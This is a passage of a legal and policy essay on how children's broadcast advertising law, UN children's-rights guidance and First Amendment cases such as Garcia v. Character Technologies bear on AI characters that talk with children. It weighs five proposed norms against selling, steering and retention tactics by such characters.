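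International children's rights law partly overlaps with the broadcast rules. *General Comment No. 25* (2021), from the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, explains how the Convention on the Rights of the Child applies online. The Committee asks governments to make sure commercial content is clearly distinguishable from everything else, which the separation principle also requires. It also asks them to ban commercial targeting based on children's actual or inferred characteristics, and advertising to children that relies on analyzing their emotions. Under that standard, a company could not use a child's apparent sadness to decide when Tully should mention the film.

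In its passage on freedom of thought, the comment says governments should ensure that automated systems are not used to influence children's behavior or emotions. Read literally, this would prohibit a character from suggesting a library book or reminding a child to brush her teeth. A narrower reading makes more sense, because the surrounding text is about manipulation and interference with belief. That reading still covers political steering, which the American broadcast rules on children's advertising leave out. The comment also protects children's rights to information and expression, so it doesn't support keeping every controversial subject from them.

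The comment has limited force in the United States, which signed the convention but never ratified it. Even in countries that ratified it, the committee's comments are authoritative guidance on the treaty but not binding law.

### Why television had less protection

American courts let the government regulate broadcasting more strictly than other media for two main reasons. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so the government could attach conditions to a license. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), it added that broadcasts enter the home and are easily accessible to children, even those too young to read. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court declined to extend this treatment to the internet, because space on it was not scarce and users then seldom came across content by accident.

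An AI toy raises Pacifica's concern at least as strongly as television did, since a four-year-old who can't read can talk to it alone. But it doesn't use a scarce public frequency, and the Court has been reluctant to limit new media to the weaker protection it gives broadcasting. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court rejected California's argument that games were different because players take part in the action, and said that the state's power to protect children did not include a general power to restrict the ideas they encounter.

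The rules on selling, however, don't depend entirely on broadcasting's special status. When the FCC defended its website rule in 2006, it relied on the weaker protection for commercial speech, which applies in any medium. A restriction on commercial speech must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no broader than necessary. The FCC argued that protecting children from overcommercialization was such an interest and that the rule affected only a tiny fraction of a station's programming. But it defended its guideline on educational programs by relying on the weaker protection for broadcast speech. A ban on selling in a character's voice could therefore probably be extended to AI more easily than a duty to teach. A court would still ask whether a label could protect children with less restriction, so evidence that labels don't work for children attached to a character would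 matter a great deal.

Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". According to the Free Speech Center, she said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". Courthouse News reported this as a ruling that language models are not speech, which goes further than she did.

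She also let the company assert its users' right to receive what the chatbot says. That right could matter more to future laws than whether the chatbot itself speaks, because a state that restricts Tully also restricts what a child can hear. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that some courts are less enthusiastic about a right to receive speech, so the defense may not succeed.

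*The Listener's First Amendment* explains that the judge let the claims about defective design and failure to warn proceed by assuming that Character.AI is a product, without deciding whether it is. The case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review her reasoning. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025) contrasts her reasoning with that of a Georgia state court, which suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech. In October 2026, a widow told a federal court that the First Amendment did not shield OpenAI in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

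*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the *Garcia* ruling was wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives the best reason for concern, warning that if chatbot output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize it. This is persuasive, and it applies to children's products too, since an official could object to Tully's remark about oil drilling and leave alone a character that praised drilling. But accepting that chatbot output is speech wouldn't protect every line equally. The film plug would still be commercial speech, which governments can regulate more strictly than political opinions.

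### Five possible norms and the objections to them

The cases suggest five norms for characters that talk with children, but following them may not be enough to protect children. Saha and colleagues found that evaluations of safeguards for young people often measure technical performance instead of protection from harm, so a company might show that its character follows a norm without showing that children are better off.

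**The character would not promote a toy, film or subscription**, whether or not anyone paid for the mention. Companies could still advertise in a voice other than the character's, or show the upgrade to a parent, who would have to pay for it anyway. They would object that free products need income and that families who can't afford a subscription would lose the most, but advertisers paid for children's television for decades while the host-selling rule was in force.

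Tully is itself merchandise, which is a harder problem. Children may want a toy Tully after an hour of stories in which nobody mentions one, just as the *Hot Wheels* cartoon could sell cars without a commercial. The norm would prohibit Tully from telling children that something is for sale or where to get it, but it wouldn't prevent the stories from making them want the toy. Judging whether a whole character is an advertisement would raise the same difficulties that the FCC avoided in 1991.

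**Recommendations only on request.** A character should wait for a child's request before recommending anything that costs money or benefits the company outside the conversation. The child would also have to raise the subject herself, so that the character couldn't prompt the request. The rule shouldn't cover other suggestions, such as games, stories and library books. A child can't ask for a book she has never heard of, and a character that waited for every request would be less useful and rather dull.

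With those limits, the norm would be little more than a ban on selling in the character's voice, with an exception for when the child asks about a product. If the child asks which dinosaur toy is best, Tully could answer, but it would have to mention other companies' products and say whether its own company earns anything from the answer. For younger children, it might be better to drop the exception and have Tully refer the question to a parent.

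**A character should not urge a child to come back.** Such invitations can be useful, because some stories come in installments and daily practice helps someone learning Spanish. Television announcers told children to tune in tomorrow, and the FCC did not count this as advertising. But an announcer said the same thing to everyone and couldn't tell when a child was trying to leave. An app can make the invitation just as a child tries to leave, and can test which wording brings the most children back.

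Parents could still set a daily reminder, and the app could save the child's place in the story. Tully could answer if the child asked when the next part was coming. The norm would stop the character from using the unfinished story, or its own feelings, to draw her back. A single friendly "see you tomorrow" probably does no harm, so this norm may be stricter than necessary. But it is much easier to check than a rule that requires officials to decide how many invitations are too many.

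A rule against unprompted contested opinions would require someone to decide what is contested. Some parents would object if Tully, a dinosaur character, said that dinosaurs lived more than 65 million years ago. If a company avoided every statement that anyone disputes, its character couldn't teach science or say that bullying is wrong. Avoiding subjects can also be a form of steering, as the doll Cayla's blocked words showed.

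The norm is workable if it covers only a few subjects, such as how people should vote, which religion is true and what laws the government should pass. The character could still state established facts, and could explain different views when a child asked. Borderline cases would still cause disputes, which is a reason to have companies publish their own lists of subjects and let parents and testers hold them to those lists, because a government list would be much more vulnerable to the EFF's objection. New York's ban on personal opinions avoids a list but also prohibits harmless encouragement.

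**Educational prompts would stay within an agenda that parents can see and set.** To count toward the FCC's educational guideline, a broadcast program had to have a written educational objective and a stated target age, and stations had to show an "E/I" symbol so that parents could find it. But a study the FCC quoted in 2004 found that only one in seven parents could correctly say what the symbol meant. Many parents would probably never open Tully's settings, so the default agenda would have to be modest, such as reading and counting, with everything else off until a parent chose it.

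The most serious objection is that parents' control can harm children. A teenager may need information her parents don't want her to have, and some parents are a danger to their children. Saha and colleagues describe how early research on online safety emphasized adult oversight, but later work argued that restrictive approaches undermined young people's autonomy and trust. An agenda should therefore govern only the subjects the character raises, not the questions it may answer. It should never block help with abuse or self-harm, and older teenagers should be able to set their own agendas.

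Parents could also see a list of what the character raised without reading the child's replies. This would tell them more about steering than a list of the child's topics, and would leave the child more privacy. It would also show how often the character interrupted. In one study that Saha and colleagues reviewed, rapid prompts from an AI system disrupted children's discussions with one another, so even a prompt that every parent would approve of can come at the wrong time.
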